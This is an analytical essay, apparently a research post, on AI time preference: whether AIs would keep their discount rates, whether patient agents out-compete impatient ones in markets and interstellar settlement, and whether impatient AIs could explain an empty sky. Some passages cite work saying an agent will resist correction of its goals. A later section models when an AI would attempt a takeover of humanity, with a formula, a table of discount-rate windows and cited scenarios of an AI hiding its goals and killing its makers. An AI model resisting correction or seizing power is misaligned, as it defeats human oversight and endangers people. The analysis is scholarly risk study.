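A commenter on *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* expected self-modifying agents to correct their discounting quickly wherever it interfered with their goals. The commenter noted that human investors often lengthen their time horizons by a factor of 10 to 100 after a little education. The prediction is reasonable if an AI's discounting is only a rule of thumb, but not if the AI's goal itself gives later goods less weight.

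Developers might give an AI such a goal without intending to. Lattimore and Hutter note that one reason to discount is to keep total reward finite for an agent that might live forever. If training turned this mathematical convenience into something the AI cared about, the AI would have reason to defend it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, which would include one with a discount rate chosen for convenience.

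### Whether an argument could change its mind

Yudkowsky has argued that pure discounting is a form of discrimination. If value shrinks by 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today justifies torturing 168 people a century from now. At the same rate, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would have justified burning more than 1.2 billion people alive in 2008. Yudkowsky also criticized designers who would give an AI a planning horizon of a thousand years, because such an AI would be willing to do something that destroyed the Galaxy a year after the horizon.

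Someone who discounts can reply that no date has to be special. A person may care more about next year than about the year after, and accept that people a century from now may just as properly care more about their own next year. This treats every generation's preferences alike, so favoring one's own time can be as legitimate as favoring one's own family. The torture example makes this harder to accept, but the discrimination argument has little force for an AI that wants only computation, since nobody is wronged if the computation happens sooner.

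Even a sound moral argument would not by itself give an AI a motive to change its discount rate. A realistic agent judges such a change by its present goals, and an exponential discounter's present goals count against changing. Yudkowsky himself holds that a rational agent may care about whatever it likes, so an AI could understand the argument perfectly and still keep its discount rate.

The argument could matter to an AI whose present goal is to do what is right, or what people would want after careful thought. Such an AI might be unsure whether this goal involves discounting, and it could treat a moral argument as evidence about the goal it already has. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning replaces the AI's utility function with a new one, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. To avoid this, the goal has to refer from the start to whatever the AI will eventually learn.

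An AI might also have no settled goal to defend. Omohundro expects early AIs to encode their goals in complicated, implicit ways and to want to clarify them before rewriting themselves. Today's language models, whose discount rates depend on the prompt, may be closer to this than to an agent with a fixed discount function. Moral arguments could influence which goals such a system settles on, but it might not become patient.

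An internal compromise could also make an AI more patient. Suppose one part of it discounts at 10% a year and another at 0.1%, and both start with an equal claim on its resources. If they divide each year's resources in proportion to the weight each gives that year, the patient part controls 99.9% of them after 70 years. The patient part could build a probe from its own share long before then.

An AI that learned its values from people might learn to discount. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that combining human preferences could preserve their time inconsistency. Most people also care more about the near future than the distant one. If the AI concluded that people would still have this preference after careful thought, it would have a moral reason to keep discounting.

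## Whether patient agents displace impatient ones

An AI that keeps its discount rate may still lose influence to AIs that save more. The AIs that settle other star systems could then be patient even if most AIs were not.

In the 1928 paper that contains the rule for interest rates, Frank Ramsey conjectured that families with different discount rates would end up in two classes, with the most patient owning all the capital and the rest living at subsistence. The economist Takashi Hayashi calls this an "uneasy" implication of the standard model of saving. At a constant interest rate, some households' wealth shrinks towards zero while others' grows without limit.

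Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). Households in his model earn wages and can save, but they can't borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the interest rate equals its discount rate. The others live on their wages, because at that interest rate they would rather spend than save.

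### How savers overtake spenders

Suppose again that an investor's satisfaction rises by the same amount every time its spending doubles. Such an investor spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year, whatever the interest rate r, so its wealth grows at r − ρ. If two investors earn the same interest, r cancels out when we compare them. After t years, the more patient one has gained on the other by a factor of

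e^((ρ₂ − ρ₁)t)

where ρ₁ is the lower discount rate and ρ₂ the higher one. The table compares an investor with a rate of 0.1% with several less patient ones.

| Discount rate of the less patient investor | Gain of the patient investor in a century | Time the patient investor needs to overtake from a millionth of the other's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000-fold | 140 years |
| 3% | 18-fold | 480 years |
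| 1% | 2.5-fold | 1,500 years |
| 0.2% | 1.1-fold | 14,000 years |

The less patient investor doesn't necessarily become poor. At an interest rate of 5%, an investor with a discount rate of 3% still gets 2% richer every year. But in an economy of constant size, the interest rate is the average of everyone's discount rates, weighted by wealth. It falls as the patient investors' share of wealth rises, until the impatient ones spend more than they earn.

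At half the speed of light, reaching the nearest star and building collectors there takes 39 years, while crossing the Galaxy takes hundreds of thousands. If patient agents displace impatient ones by saving, they would therefore probably do so too late to decide who launches first, but early enough to affect who owns most of the Galaxy.

### A patient minority can pay for the voyage

Patient agents can influence expansion long before they own most of the wealth. Suppose the AIs in an economy of constant size all have logarithmic value and can trade claims to energy at any future date. The market's discount function is then the average of their discount functions, weighted by how much each AI spends today. The most patient AI therefore determines the weight the market gives to the far future, just as the lowest possible rate did for a single AI that was unsure of its discount rate and averaged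 in the same way.

Suppose that nearly all the AIs discount at 10%, while one, with a millionth of the wealth, discounts at 0.1%. This patient AI saves so much that it does only about a hundred-millionth of the spending. The slow probe to the nearest star has a payoff lag of 455 years, so the impatient AIs value it at less than a thousandth of its launch energy. But the star's output would sell on the market for about 7 billion times the launch energy, even though a second star would halve the price of energy. An impatient AI that didn't care about the star could therefore build the probe, sell the claim to the star's output and spend the proceeds.

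Patient AIs can displace impatient ones in a market only if contracts hold for centuries. Even without such contracts, a patient AI could launch a probe itself with the energy it normally uses in a second and a half. A single patient AI in a market of impatient ones could therefore start an interstellar expedition, as long as nobody stopped it.

### When savers do not take over

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend Becker's result to economies with uncertainty, where agents may also disagree about what will happen. When resources are allocated so that nobody can gain without someone else losing, as happens when agents can insure against every event, long-run survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

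A patient AI can lose its wealth through bad forecasts. Suppose that each year is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the AIs bet on which it will be. A patient AI that gives good years a 65% chance bets too heavily on them, which lowers its growth rate by about 4.7 percentage points compared with an accurate forecaster. In the simplest case, this loss adds to its discount rate, and the AI with the lower total displaces the other. If the patient AI's discount rate is 0.1%, its total is 4.8%, so an accurate AI with a discount rate of 3% displaces it. If it had put the chance at 60%, the loss would have been about 2 points, and it would have displaced the accurate AI.

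The patient AI can also learn. Blume and Easley find that, all else equal, the market favours agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided they did not rule out the truth at the start. As such an AI learns, it loses less from bad forecasts and keeps its advantage from saving more.

The result applies to an economy whose total resources are bounded, but while resources grow at a rate g, the agent with the lowest ρ + ηg grows richer faster than the others. Here η is again how quickly extra energy loses value as an agent gets richer. An AI with a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 4 grows richer more slowly than one with a ρ of 3% and an η of 1 whenever growth is above 0.97% a year. Although the first AI is more patient, it expects to be so much richer later that it sees little point in saving. If growth comes from territory that expands at a steady speed in all directions, the growth rate drops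 below 0.97% after about 310 years, and the patient AI then begins to catch up.

Blume and Easley show that if agents can't insure against every event, their attitudes to risk can affect which of them survive, and the market may no longer select the patient or the well informed. For example, an impatient AI that can't insure against a disaster might save as a precaution, and so keep wealth it would otherwise have spent.

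New arrivals can also dilute patient agents' share of capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin) models an economy that new agents keep entering with no wealth. In some cases the most patient agents still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient ones keep part of it. An economy that keeps producing new AIs with no wealth might resemble the second case.

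The most serious threat to a saver is probably expropriation. An investor with a discount rate of 0.1% loses its whole advantage over one with a rate of 3% if someone takes half of the patient investor's wealth every 24 years on average. This assumes the impatient investor escapes seizure, perhaps because it has less to take.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about donors who invest now to give later, counts an event as expropriation only if it threatens an investor's whole position. A commenter objected that two chances of losing half might be about as bad as one chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same, but the odds of survival differ. An investor with a 1% yearly chance of losing everything has only about one chance in 120 of lasting the 480 years in the table. One with a 2% yearly chance of losing half its wealth survives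 and keeps about half its growth advantage.

### The discount rate that evolution favours

Billions of years of competition have produced creatures as impatient as people, which is surprising if patient agents win in the long run. The anthropologist Alan Rogers argued in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) that evolution favours a particular discount rate.

Suppose a mother can give up something that would help her survive, so that her daughter gets a similar benefit at the same age, one generation later. A gene that makes the mother do this has a one in two chance of being in the daughter. The daughter's benefit must therefore be twice as large for the gene to break even. If i is the yearly rate of return and T is the length of a generation, the condition in a population of constant size is

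e^(iT) = 2, or i = ln(2)/T

Rogers uses a generation of 28.9 years, from data on Taiwan in 1906, which gives a discount rate of 2.4% a year. In a growing population, each later birth is a smaller share of the total, so the population growth rate is added to the discount rate. Rogers assumes that population growth was close to zero for most of prehistory and concludes that real interest rates should be around 2%.

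The factor of two arises only because the benefit passes to a child. Rogers finds no pure discounting in a population of constant size when people invest for their own later use. Age still matters, because a benefit does more for the survival of a person's genes when they have more children ahead of them. Rogers estimates that a woman of 20 should value a survival benefit she will receive at 40 about 53% as much as the same benefit now.

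One objection is that this argument depends mostly on ageing. A mother who stayed fertile and healthy forever could keep the investment for herself, and its return would count in full. An ageing mother gives it to her daughter, for half the genetic benefit, only because she will be old or dead when the return arrives. Rogers lists declining fertility among the causes of impatience, but the 2% rate depends on ageing even more than the formula suggests.

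The rate may not be reliable even for people. Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, notes that measured discount rates are typically above 10%. Collins also reports that the economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes argue the result depends on unrealistic assumptions. For example, Rogers considers a single transfer from mother to daughter, though a mother could help her daughter at many ages. Robson and Szentes also show that the favoured rate depends on how the risk of death changes with age.

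An AI that copied itself whole would share all its goals with the copy, unlike the mother in Rogers's model, so the ln(2)/T term disappears from the discount rate, leaving only the population's growth rate. While copies multiply quickly, they should discount the future steeply, since an early copy can leave more descendants than a late one. When growth slows, the discount rate that selection favours also falls.

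In a 1997 mailing-list discussion, Hanson applied such models to immortal beings and beings that clone or design their offspring. These beings would be patient but also grow as fast as possible, more like self-replicating machines than the contemplative immortals of science fiction. Hanson added that a meme, an idea that spreads from mind to mind, could be less patient than a gene. If a meme has only a 10% chance of being in the next host, a return delayed until then has to be ten times as large. Over a 28.9-year generation, that means a discount rate of 8% a year.

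The same calculation applies to an AI whose copies sometimes lose its goals. If the goals had a 99% chance of surviving each 51-year hop between stars, selection would favour an extra discount rate of only about 0.02% a year. Accurate copying would therefore remove one of the main reasons evolved creatures are impatient.

In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), Hanson expects competition eventually to favour organizations and other groups that care about the distant future and can plan for it. So far, competition has mostly produced sophisticated behaviour aimed at the short term. Foragers planned little further than a single hunt, farmers learned to store grain for winter, and modern organizations can manage modest plans over a few years.

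The post suggests that people who make very long plans have poor incentives, because a failed five-year plan can ruin a career, while someone can build a long career on a fifty-year plan that fails later. It proposes experiments with prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and with investment funds that can reinvest everything they earn. Competition could plausibly move in this direction, but there is little historical evidence of how long that might take. A patient agent also has to be good at planning, because a bad forecast does more harm the longer the agent waits.

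### What wins at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks which colonists would come to dominate a wave of settlement that had been spreading for a long time. There is no market in unowned stars, and in the model an empty star system goes to whoever lands there first. Colonies make their own decisions, and their values vary or mutate enough for selection to act on them. Their technology has stopped improving.

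A colony lands, builds up its resources and launches N probes, which Hanson calls seeds. If it takes A launches for one probe to survive the flight, N/A successors arrive on average. Each hop covers a distance x and takes a time T, including the stay at the star before launch. The fastest lineage that can sustain itself is the one that solves

maximize x/T, with N/A at least 1

At the leading edge, N/A must be exactly 1. If each colony there had two surviving successors on average, some lineage could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept heavier losses, and pull ahead of the rest. This would continue until only one probe from each colony survived on average, however many it launched.

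Sturdier probes are extremely valuable. If the risk per light-year is constant, Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary probes are worth a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. Colonists at the edge would use nearly all their resources to get a single successor to the next star.

They would still not leave immediately. With a constant risk per light-year, Hanson's conditions imply that a colony should launch when its current growth rate has fallen to

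ln(N)/s

where s is the number of years since it landed. This is roughly its average growth rate so far. Before that point, staying longer lets it launch enough extra probes to fly farther, and the longer flight more than makes up for the delay.

A colony might take 31 years to surround a Sun-like star with collectors, then save energy to launch 20 kg fusion probes at half the speed of light. The saved energy doubles between the first month and the second, but its percentage growth soon slows. After about ten months, the colony has enough energy for 36 million billion probes and should launch them all. If 1% are lost per light-year, on average one would survive a flight of about 3,800 light-years.

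Hanson suggests that the same reasoning applies to the first launch, so colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth there began to slow. That fits the earlier finding that fast growth at home can justify delaying an expensive launch, though not for long.

### Speed is not thrift

In Hanson's model, settlement eventually becomes a steady wave, and the value of a new colony depends only on how far behind the wave's front it is. A return in a million years counts as much as one today if both arrive equally close to the front. Hanson describes colonists as having "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave.

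Colonists shaped by this kind of selection are very impatient about everything else. A return that stays at the old star loses value as the front moves away. At the moment of launch, the colony discounts such a return at the rate its resources are growing, about 120% a year in the example above. This is higher than the 76% that would keep an ordinary discounting AI from making a 10-light-year hop, so these colonists would care even less about the future of their home star than an AI too impatient to leave.

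Agents that spread quickly therefore have the advantage at the frontier, whether or not they use their resources well. An AI that saved fuel by flying at a tenth of the speed of light would fall behind, even if its discount rate were zero. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the large trunks. Projects such as collecting most of a star's light might take too long for colonists in a hurry, so vast resources could remain unused.

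A slower, thriftier group might come later and use what the first wave left. Hanson leaves this possibility mostly unexplored, but calculates that a second wave from the same origin would cover less than half the first wave's volume if it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed. The model also lacks a careful treatment of colonies that coordinate, enforce property rights or gradually change their preferences.

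### How much speed impatience costs

An impatient AI can keep up with a patient one only if it is willing to launch equally long flights. To expand past the farthest star it considers worth a direct flight, it has to rely on colonies, and each stop adds 31 years of building. The table shows how this limits the speed of the frontier for the fusion probe at half the speed of light, ignoring losses on the way.

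| Pure discount rate | Farthest star worth a direct flight | Frontier speed, as a share of light speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22,600 light-years | 50% | 200,000 years |
| 1% | 2,130 light-years | 49.6% | 201,000 years |
| 5% | 397 light-years | 48% | 208,000 years |
| 10% | 187 light-years | 46% | 217,000 years |
| 50% | 23 light-years | 30% | 332,000 years |

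Whether these differences matter depends on where the competitors start. If an AI with a discount rate of 5% and one with a rate of 0.1% launch the same probes from the same solar system on the same day, they reach stars within 397 light-years at the same time. Farther out, the patient AI's direct probes arrive at least 31 years earlier, so it can claim nearly the whole Galaxy. But if the two start on opposite sides of the Galaxy, the impatient AI settles about 49% of the distance between them before they meet.

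The impatient AI has little reason to mind losing the distant stars, but its influence on the far future still shrinks, and the Galaxy fills up either way.

Saving can also win a race directly. In an example by Sandberg, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and uses them at once to reach a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group, launching immediately, would need 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to gather resources for at least seven years but no more than 40, or the richer group still wins. (The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.)

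### Too few generations

Selection needs many generations to change what colonists want. Crossing the Galaxy takes about 10,000 generations in 10-light-year hops, but only 26 in hops of 3,800 light-years. The direct-launch design, which sends probes from one solar system straight to other galaxies, might involve only a few generations. Sandberg contrasts this with Hanson's model and suggests that competition within the expanding civilization could then lead to different strategies. The goals of the AI that launched first might therefore matter more than anything that evolved along the way.

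Carl Shulman made a related argument in 2012 about two civilizations that begin expanding from neighbouring places at the same time. One wants only to spread, while the other wants to fill the stars with happy lives. He argued that the second could spread almost as fast, because it could postpone everything else until its probes had reached the most distant galaxies.

The probes would need to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but these might take up only a billionth of their data storage. Shulman guessed that the extra weight could slow them by one part in a trillion. By the time the other civilization's probes had travelled 10 billion light-years, these probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance differences in dust and in the distances between stars would matter far more.

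In an endless universe, even this small difference would eventually be decisive. In our universe, the expansion of space limits how far anyone can travel, so colonization ends before the difference can matter. Shulman also expected digital copying to prevent most of the mutations that Hanson's selection process depends on.

A commenter agreed with Shulman, but only for colonists with the foresight and self-control to compete first and enjoy the resources later. Another replied that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. But for an impatient AI, waiting until the race is over would defeat the purpose of competing. Shulman's argument therefore shows that patient agents with very different goals can survive at the frontier, but it gives much less reason to think impatient ones can.

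### Building impatience in

If patient agents tend to gain control, someone who wants to limit an AI's power might make it impatient. A commenter on LessWrong proposed giving AIs a steep discount rate for this reason. The commenter discounted their own future by about 1% a year and thought nearly everyone would accept such a rate.

Another participant asked them what would happen if they negotiated with someone whose discount rate was 0.1%. The less patient person would trade away resources in the distant future for more resources now, and "almost the entire future of the universe" would follow the patient person's values. If they compromised in the same way as the two parts of a single AI, the patient person would control 99.9% of each year's resources after about 770 years. Both would agree to this, since each would get what they wanted.

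The first commenter accepted this and saw it as a reason to make AIs impatient. A very patient AI is hard to influence through trade, because nothing people can offer now is worth much compared with what it could gain later. An impatient one would spend its earnings instead of investing them and would keep coming back to trade.

A critic replied that the AI would soon "have all the chips", leaving people with nothing to bargain with. The critic thought the danger came from the AI's power, whatever its discount rate, and that it would be better to make the AI want what people want in the first place.

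The proposal has some merit if everyone respects property rights. Suppose AIs with a discount rate of 10% own all but a millionth of the wealth, and people with a discount rate of 2% own the rest. If both have logarithmic utility and earn the same interest rate, people will be wealthier than the AIs after about 170 years.

But steep discounting would also make it harder to hold the AIs to a bargain during those years, as it does with distant colonies. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a punishment 50 years away counts less than 1% as much as the same punishment today.

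The two commenters also disagreed about whether an AI that cares about human welfare should discount future welfare. The proposer argued that it should use the same rate as people. With a higher rate, it could threaten them with a terrible future that mattered little to it, and with a lower rate, it could threaten to make them wait. The critic answered that an AI that wants for people what they want for themselves would follow their preferences about timing without any discounting of its own.

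An AI's built-in discount rate would have to be far above 10% to prevent interstellar expansion. Even then, anyone more patient could hire the AI to build a probe, as long as they paid it soon enough.

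## A single impatient AI, and whether impatience explains an empty sky

Selection removes impatient agents only where agents differ, pass on their differences and compete for the same resources. An AI that took over its whole solar system could end all three conditions. Its copies would share one discount rate, and no rival would be left to save more than it did or reach the next star first. Such a singleton might stay impatient for as long as its star lasted.

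Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that choosing the future, instead of leaving it to competition, takes at least one of three things: a world government that can ban practices that would otherwise win, coordination among rivals strong enough to do the same, or a defensive advantage so large that a ruler can ignore everyone else. A singleton counts as a world government, and distance may give it a defensive advantage too. Farmers displaced foragers almost everywhere, but foragers on some remote islands kept their way of life until ships could reach them. A lone AI orbiting its own star is in much the same position as those islanders.

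A single AI could keep its values for longer than any human ruler. Assadi notes that an AI need not age or die, so it has no successors to disagree with it. If its goals drift despite error correction, it can restore an earlier version of itself, and an exponential discounter would want to do so.

### How the singleton could fail to stay home

To have an even chance of staying home for five billion years, the singleton would need a yearly chance of a lapse below about one in seven billion. The only dangerous lapses are those that make part of the AI more patient, because that part may launch a self-replicating probe before anyone corrects the fault. Copying errors are probably the smallest danger, though, since checksums catch nearly all of them and bring their benefit soon enough that even a very impatient AI would use them.

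Delegates with longer horizons are harder to rule out. The singleton might inherit a patient mining or maintenance system from its makers, or build one because such a system does the job well. A delegate that controlled a billionth of the Sun's output could collect enough energy in 14 seconds to send a 10 kg probe off at 99% of light speed.

A singleton too impatient to settle distant stars would have little reason to stop someone else from settling them, because impatience only makes it indifferent to those stars. For example, an AI with a discount rate of 100% a year is just too impatient to send a fusion probe to the nearest star. Even if it were certain that someone else's colony would come back after forty years and seize everything, it would spend at most 5 × 10¹⁶ joules today to prevent that. This is less than a hundredth of the energy in the launch, so the theft of the launch energy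 would matter more to it than the invasion.

The third danger is that another civilization arrives. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues model "loud" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. They estimate that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. An AI at a star like ours could expect visitors on a similar timescale, well before the star died.

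The threat of such visitors would give only a very patient AI a reason to expand first. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an argument by James Miller and D. Felton that even a peaceful species should colonize its neighbourhood in self-defence. But an AI would spend one probe's worth of energy today to save its star from an attack 200 million years from now only if its discount rate were below about 0.000025% a year.

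An impatient AI would start to care about attackers once they were close. At a rate of 341%, it would give up 3.5 days of the Sun's output to stop a total loss one year ahead, but only 14 billionths of a second of output if the loss were ten years ahead. If attackers set out from 100 light-years away at 99% of light speed, the light from their launch would give it about a year's warning. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* points out that defenders can have far more equipment at home than attackers can bring, so the AI might even win. The outcome of the battle hardly matters for the empty sky, though, because the expanders would already have settled the space around the AI.

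### Patient enough to take over, too impatient to leave

In 2024 the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested that intelligent machines might not be expansionist, because natural selection would not have shaped them. One objection is that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to be content with one star afterwards. Steep discounting could explain why such an AI would stay home, since a takeover pays off much sooner than an interstellar voyage. Its discount rate would have to be low enough to make the takeover worthwhile but too high to justify the voyage.

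At a discount rate of 341% a year, the break-even rate for a voyage that brings returns after ten years, a benefit one year away keeps 3% of its value, so a long takeover would not look attractive to the AI either. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagines an AI that hides its real goals and cooperates with its developers until it is strong enough to act. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a scenario with a shorter final stage, in which an AI builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months before killing them with biological weapons.

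Suppose an AI could have a gigawatt of power to use as it liked if it never rebelled. To take over, it has to give that up for T years, after which it controls the 20 terawatts or so that humanity uses, 20,000 times as much. Both supplies last indefinitely, so it attempts the takeover if

ρ < ln(20,000) / T

The table compares this limit with the break-even rate for the nearest star. The third column assumes that the star yields returns after ten years. The last column assumes 39 years, which is how long it takes at half the speed of light, including the time to build collectors.

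| Time the takeover needs | Highest rate at which the AI attempts it | Window with a ten-year voyage | Window with a 39-year voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 495% | 341% to 495% | 97% to 495% |
| 3 months | 3,960% | 341% to 3,960% | 97% to 3,960% |
| 2 weeks | 25,800% | 341% to 25,800% | 97% to 25,800% |

If a takeover lasts two years and a voyage ten, an AI will take over but stay home only if it halves the value of a good with every 51 to 74 days of delay. If it thinks its takeover has less than about a 5% chance of success, no discount rate meets both conditions. Rapid growth after the takeover would widen the range a little. If the AI's machines doubled every month until they used all the Sun's output, the upper limit on its discount rate would rise from 495% to about 750% a year. The AI would then fill its own system and stop, and surveys that look for waste heat from whole galaxies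 would miss it.

Nobody knows how likely an AI's discount rate is to fall in this range. As a rough guide, if the rate is between 0.1% and 100,000%, with the same chance for each factor of ten, the narrowest window in the table has a probability of about 3%, and the window for a three-month takeover and a 39-year voyage has a probability of about 27%. The rates that *EconEvals* measured for current language models were all below 25%, so there is no sign that these models are in this range.

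An AI above the window doesn't help to explain the empty sky either. It is too impatient for a long takeover, so its makers may survive and go to the stars themselves, or build a more patient AI. Impatience can explain why both the makers and their machines are missing only if nearly every civilization builds an AI inside the window.

Fast thinking widens the window for an AI that discounts by its own clock, because it speeds up the AI's planning but not its probes. With a discount rate of 1% per subjective year, the AI would accept up to 990 subjective years of planning, however fast it ran, but it would refuse the ten-year voyage if it ran at more than 341 times calendar speed. If a takeover required only thought, every AI with that rate running above that speed would be in the window. If a takeover also required three months of building, the window's upper limit would be about 4,000 times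 calendar speed.

But an AI like this could launch a probe and switch itself off until the new star was ready. A successful takeover would make the pause safer, because the rivals that might have attacked it while it was off would be gone. So fast thinking is a weak explanation unless something prevents the AI from pausing.

A hard cutoff is a more promising explanation than a discount rate. An AI with a cutoff would take over but stay home if its horizon were longer than the takeover and shorter than the voyage, which means between two and ten years in the narrowest case and between three months and 39 years in a more generous one. Developers are also much more likely to give an AI a five-year task than a discount rate of 400%. If the cutoff is a fixed date, the AI has no reason to do anything after that date, so it could kill its makers and then leave its star system silent.

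### From one AI to all of them

A single AI impatient enough to stay home would explain only why its own star is quiet. Carl Shulman, like Hanson in 1996, argues that too small a payoff from expansion is not a plausible major reason for the empty sky, because it would require extreme convergence among civilizations.

If each of N independent AIs has a chance q of being patient enough to expand, the chance that none of them is patient enough is (1 − q)^N.

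| Number of independent AIs | Chance that none expands, if each has a 1% chance of being patient enough | The same, if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 150 | 22% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

Impatience explains an empty sky well if there are only a few AIs. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* accepts that almost any sociological explanation may be right when civilizations are few. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that it is easy to imagine two or three civilizations all deciding against colonizing, but much harder to believe this of dozens. It calculates that, with an average of one technological civilization per galaxy, perhaps 150 would have had enough time to colonize the Earth at least a billion years ago.

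N should count AIs rather than civilizations, unless each civilization ends up with a singleton. Assadi sets a lower limit on the probability that competition decides a civilization's future by multiplying the chances that world government, strong coordination and defensive advantage are each absent. If each has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the previous ones are absent, the limit is 12.5%. Out of 1,000 civilizations, about 125 would then have freely competing AIs, and in each, a single patient AI could fund the first probe. The chance that all 1,000 civilizations avoid this competition is about 10⁻⁵⁸.

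### A shared cause of impatience

The calculation changes if AIs are impatient for the same reason. Developers on many planets might find that short horizons make AIs easier to control, or might train AIs to discount the future so that the total reward stays finite. The AIs' preferences would then not be independent, and 1,000 AIs might amount to only a few separate chances for a patient AI to arise.

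Suppose the share of patient AIs is 1% on average but could be much higher or lower, depending on how AI usually develops. Finding one patient AI makes it more likely that the next one is patient. The table shows how much this matters when the unknown share follows a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion.

| Chance that a second AI is patient, if the first one is | Chance that none of 1,000 AIs expands | Chance that none of a million expands |
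|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.004% | 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 1.1% | 0.1% | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 2% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 11% | 65% | 35% |

Even a weak connection between AIs makes it much more likely that they all stay home. If each of 1,000 AIs independently has a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that all of them stay home is 0.004%. That chance becomes about 2,000 times as high if a second AI's chance of expanding rises to 2% when the first expands. The 0.004% figure is therefore a good argument against the AIs all being impatient by coincidence, but a poor one against their impatience having a common cause.

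Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found the same effect in a different problem. In a toy example, they multiply nine factors, each equal to 0.1, to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because one very low factor reduces the chance of life at every star.

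Anyone who argues that impatience is correlated across civilizations still has to identify the common cause. Physics is the same everywhere, but it does not fix a discount rate. Similar training could produce similar AIs, but it would have to produce extreme impatience or a short cutoff on nearly every planet, and keep doing so in each new generation of AIs. Ivliev argues that rational AI would not remove differences in values and might sharpen them. A single civilization that trained its AIs differently for one century might fill the Galaxy.

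Many different AIs might also all stay home because they are forced to. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that we might live inside the territory of an old civilization that prevents others from expanding. This explanation fails if that civilization is impatient too, because it would have to spread through the Galaxy before it could police it.

### Impatience or an empty Galaxy

Hanson and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the Galaxy is full of impatient AIs. In their model, loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, and they estimate how common loud ones are by assuming that humanity appeared around the time such civilizations typically begin. On that estimate, we should expect another quiet civilization in our Galaxy's history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations turn loud. If one AI in 100 were patient enough to expand, there would be only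 about one impatient AI for every hundred galaxies, and our sky would be quiet mostly because no one else was there.

This is also the simpler explanation. Ivliev prefers it because it does not depend on many independent civilizations all showing the same restraint. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord recombined published estimates of how common civilizations are and found about a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

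We can use that figure for a rough comparison. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Galaxy has no other civilizations and a 70% chance that it has many, and let w be the chance that, if there are many, a common cause keeps all their AIs at home. If we leave out every other explanation, the probability that impatience is responsible for the silence is

0.7w / (0.3 + 0.7w)

This comes to 2% if w is 1%, and 19% if w is 10%. Impatience becomes as likely as an empty Galaxy only if w is about 43%. That seems far too high for a cause that nobody has yet identified and that would have to work on nearly every AI for billions of years.
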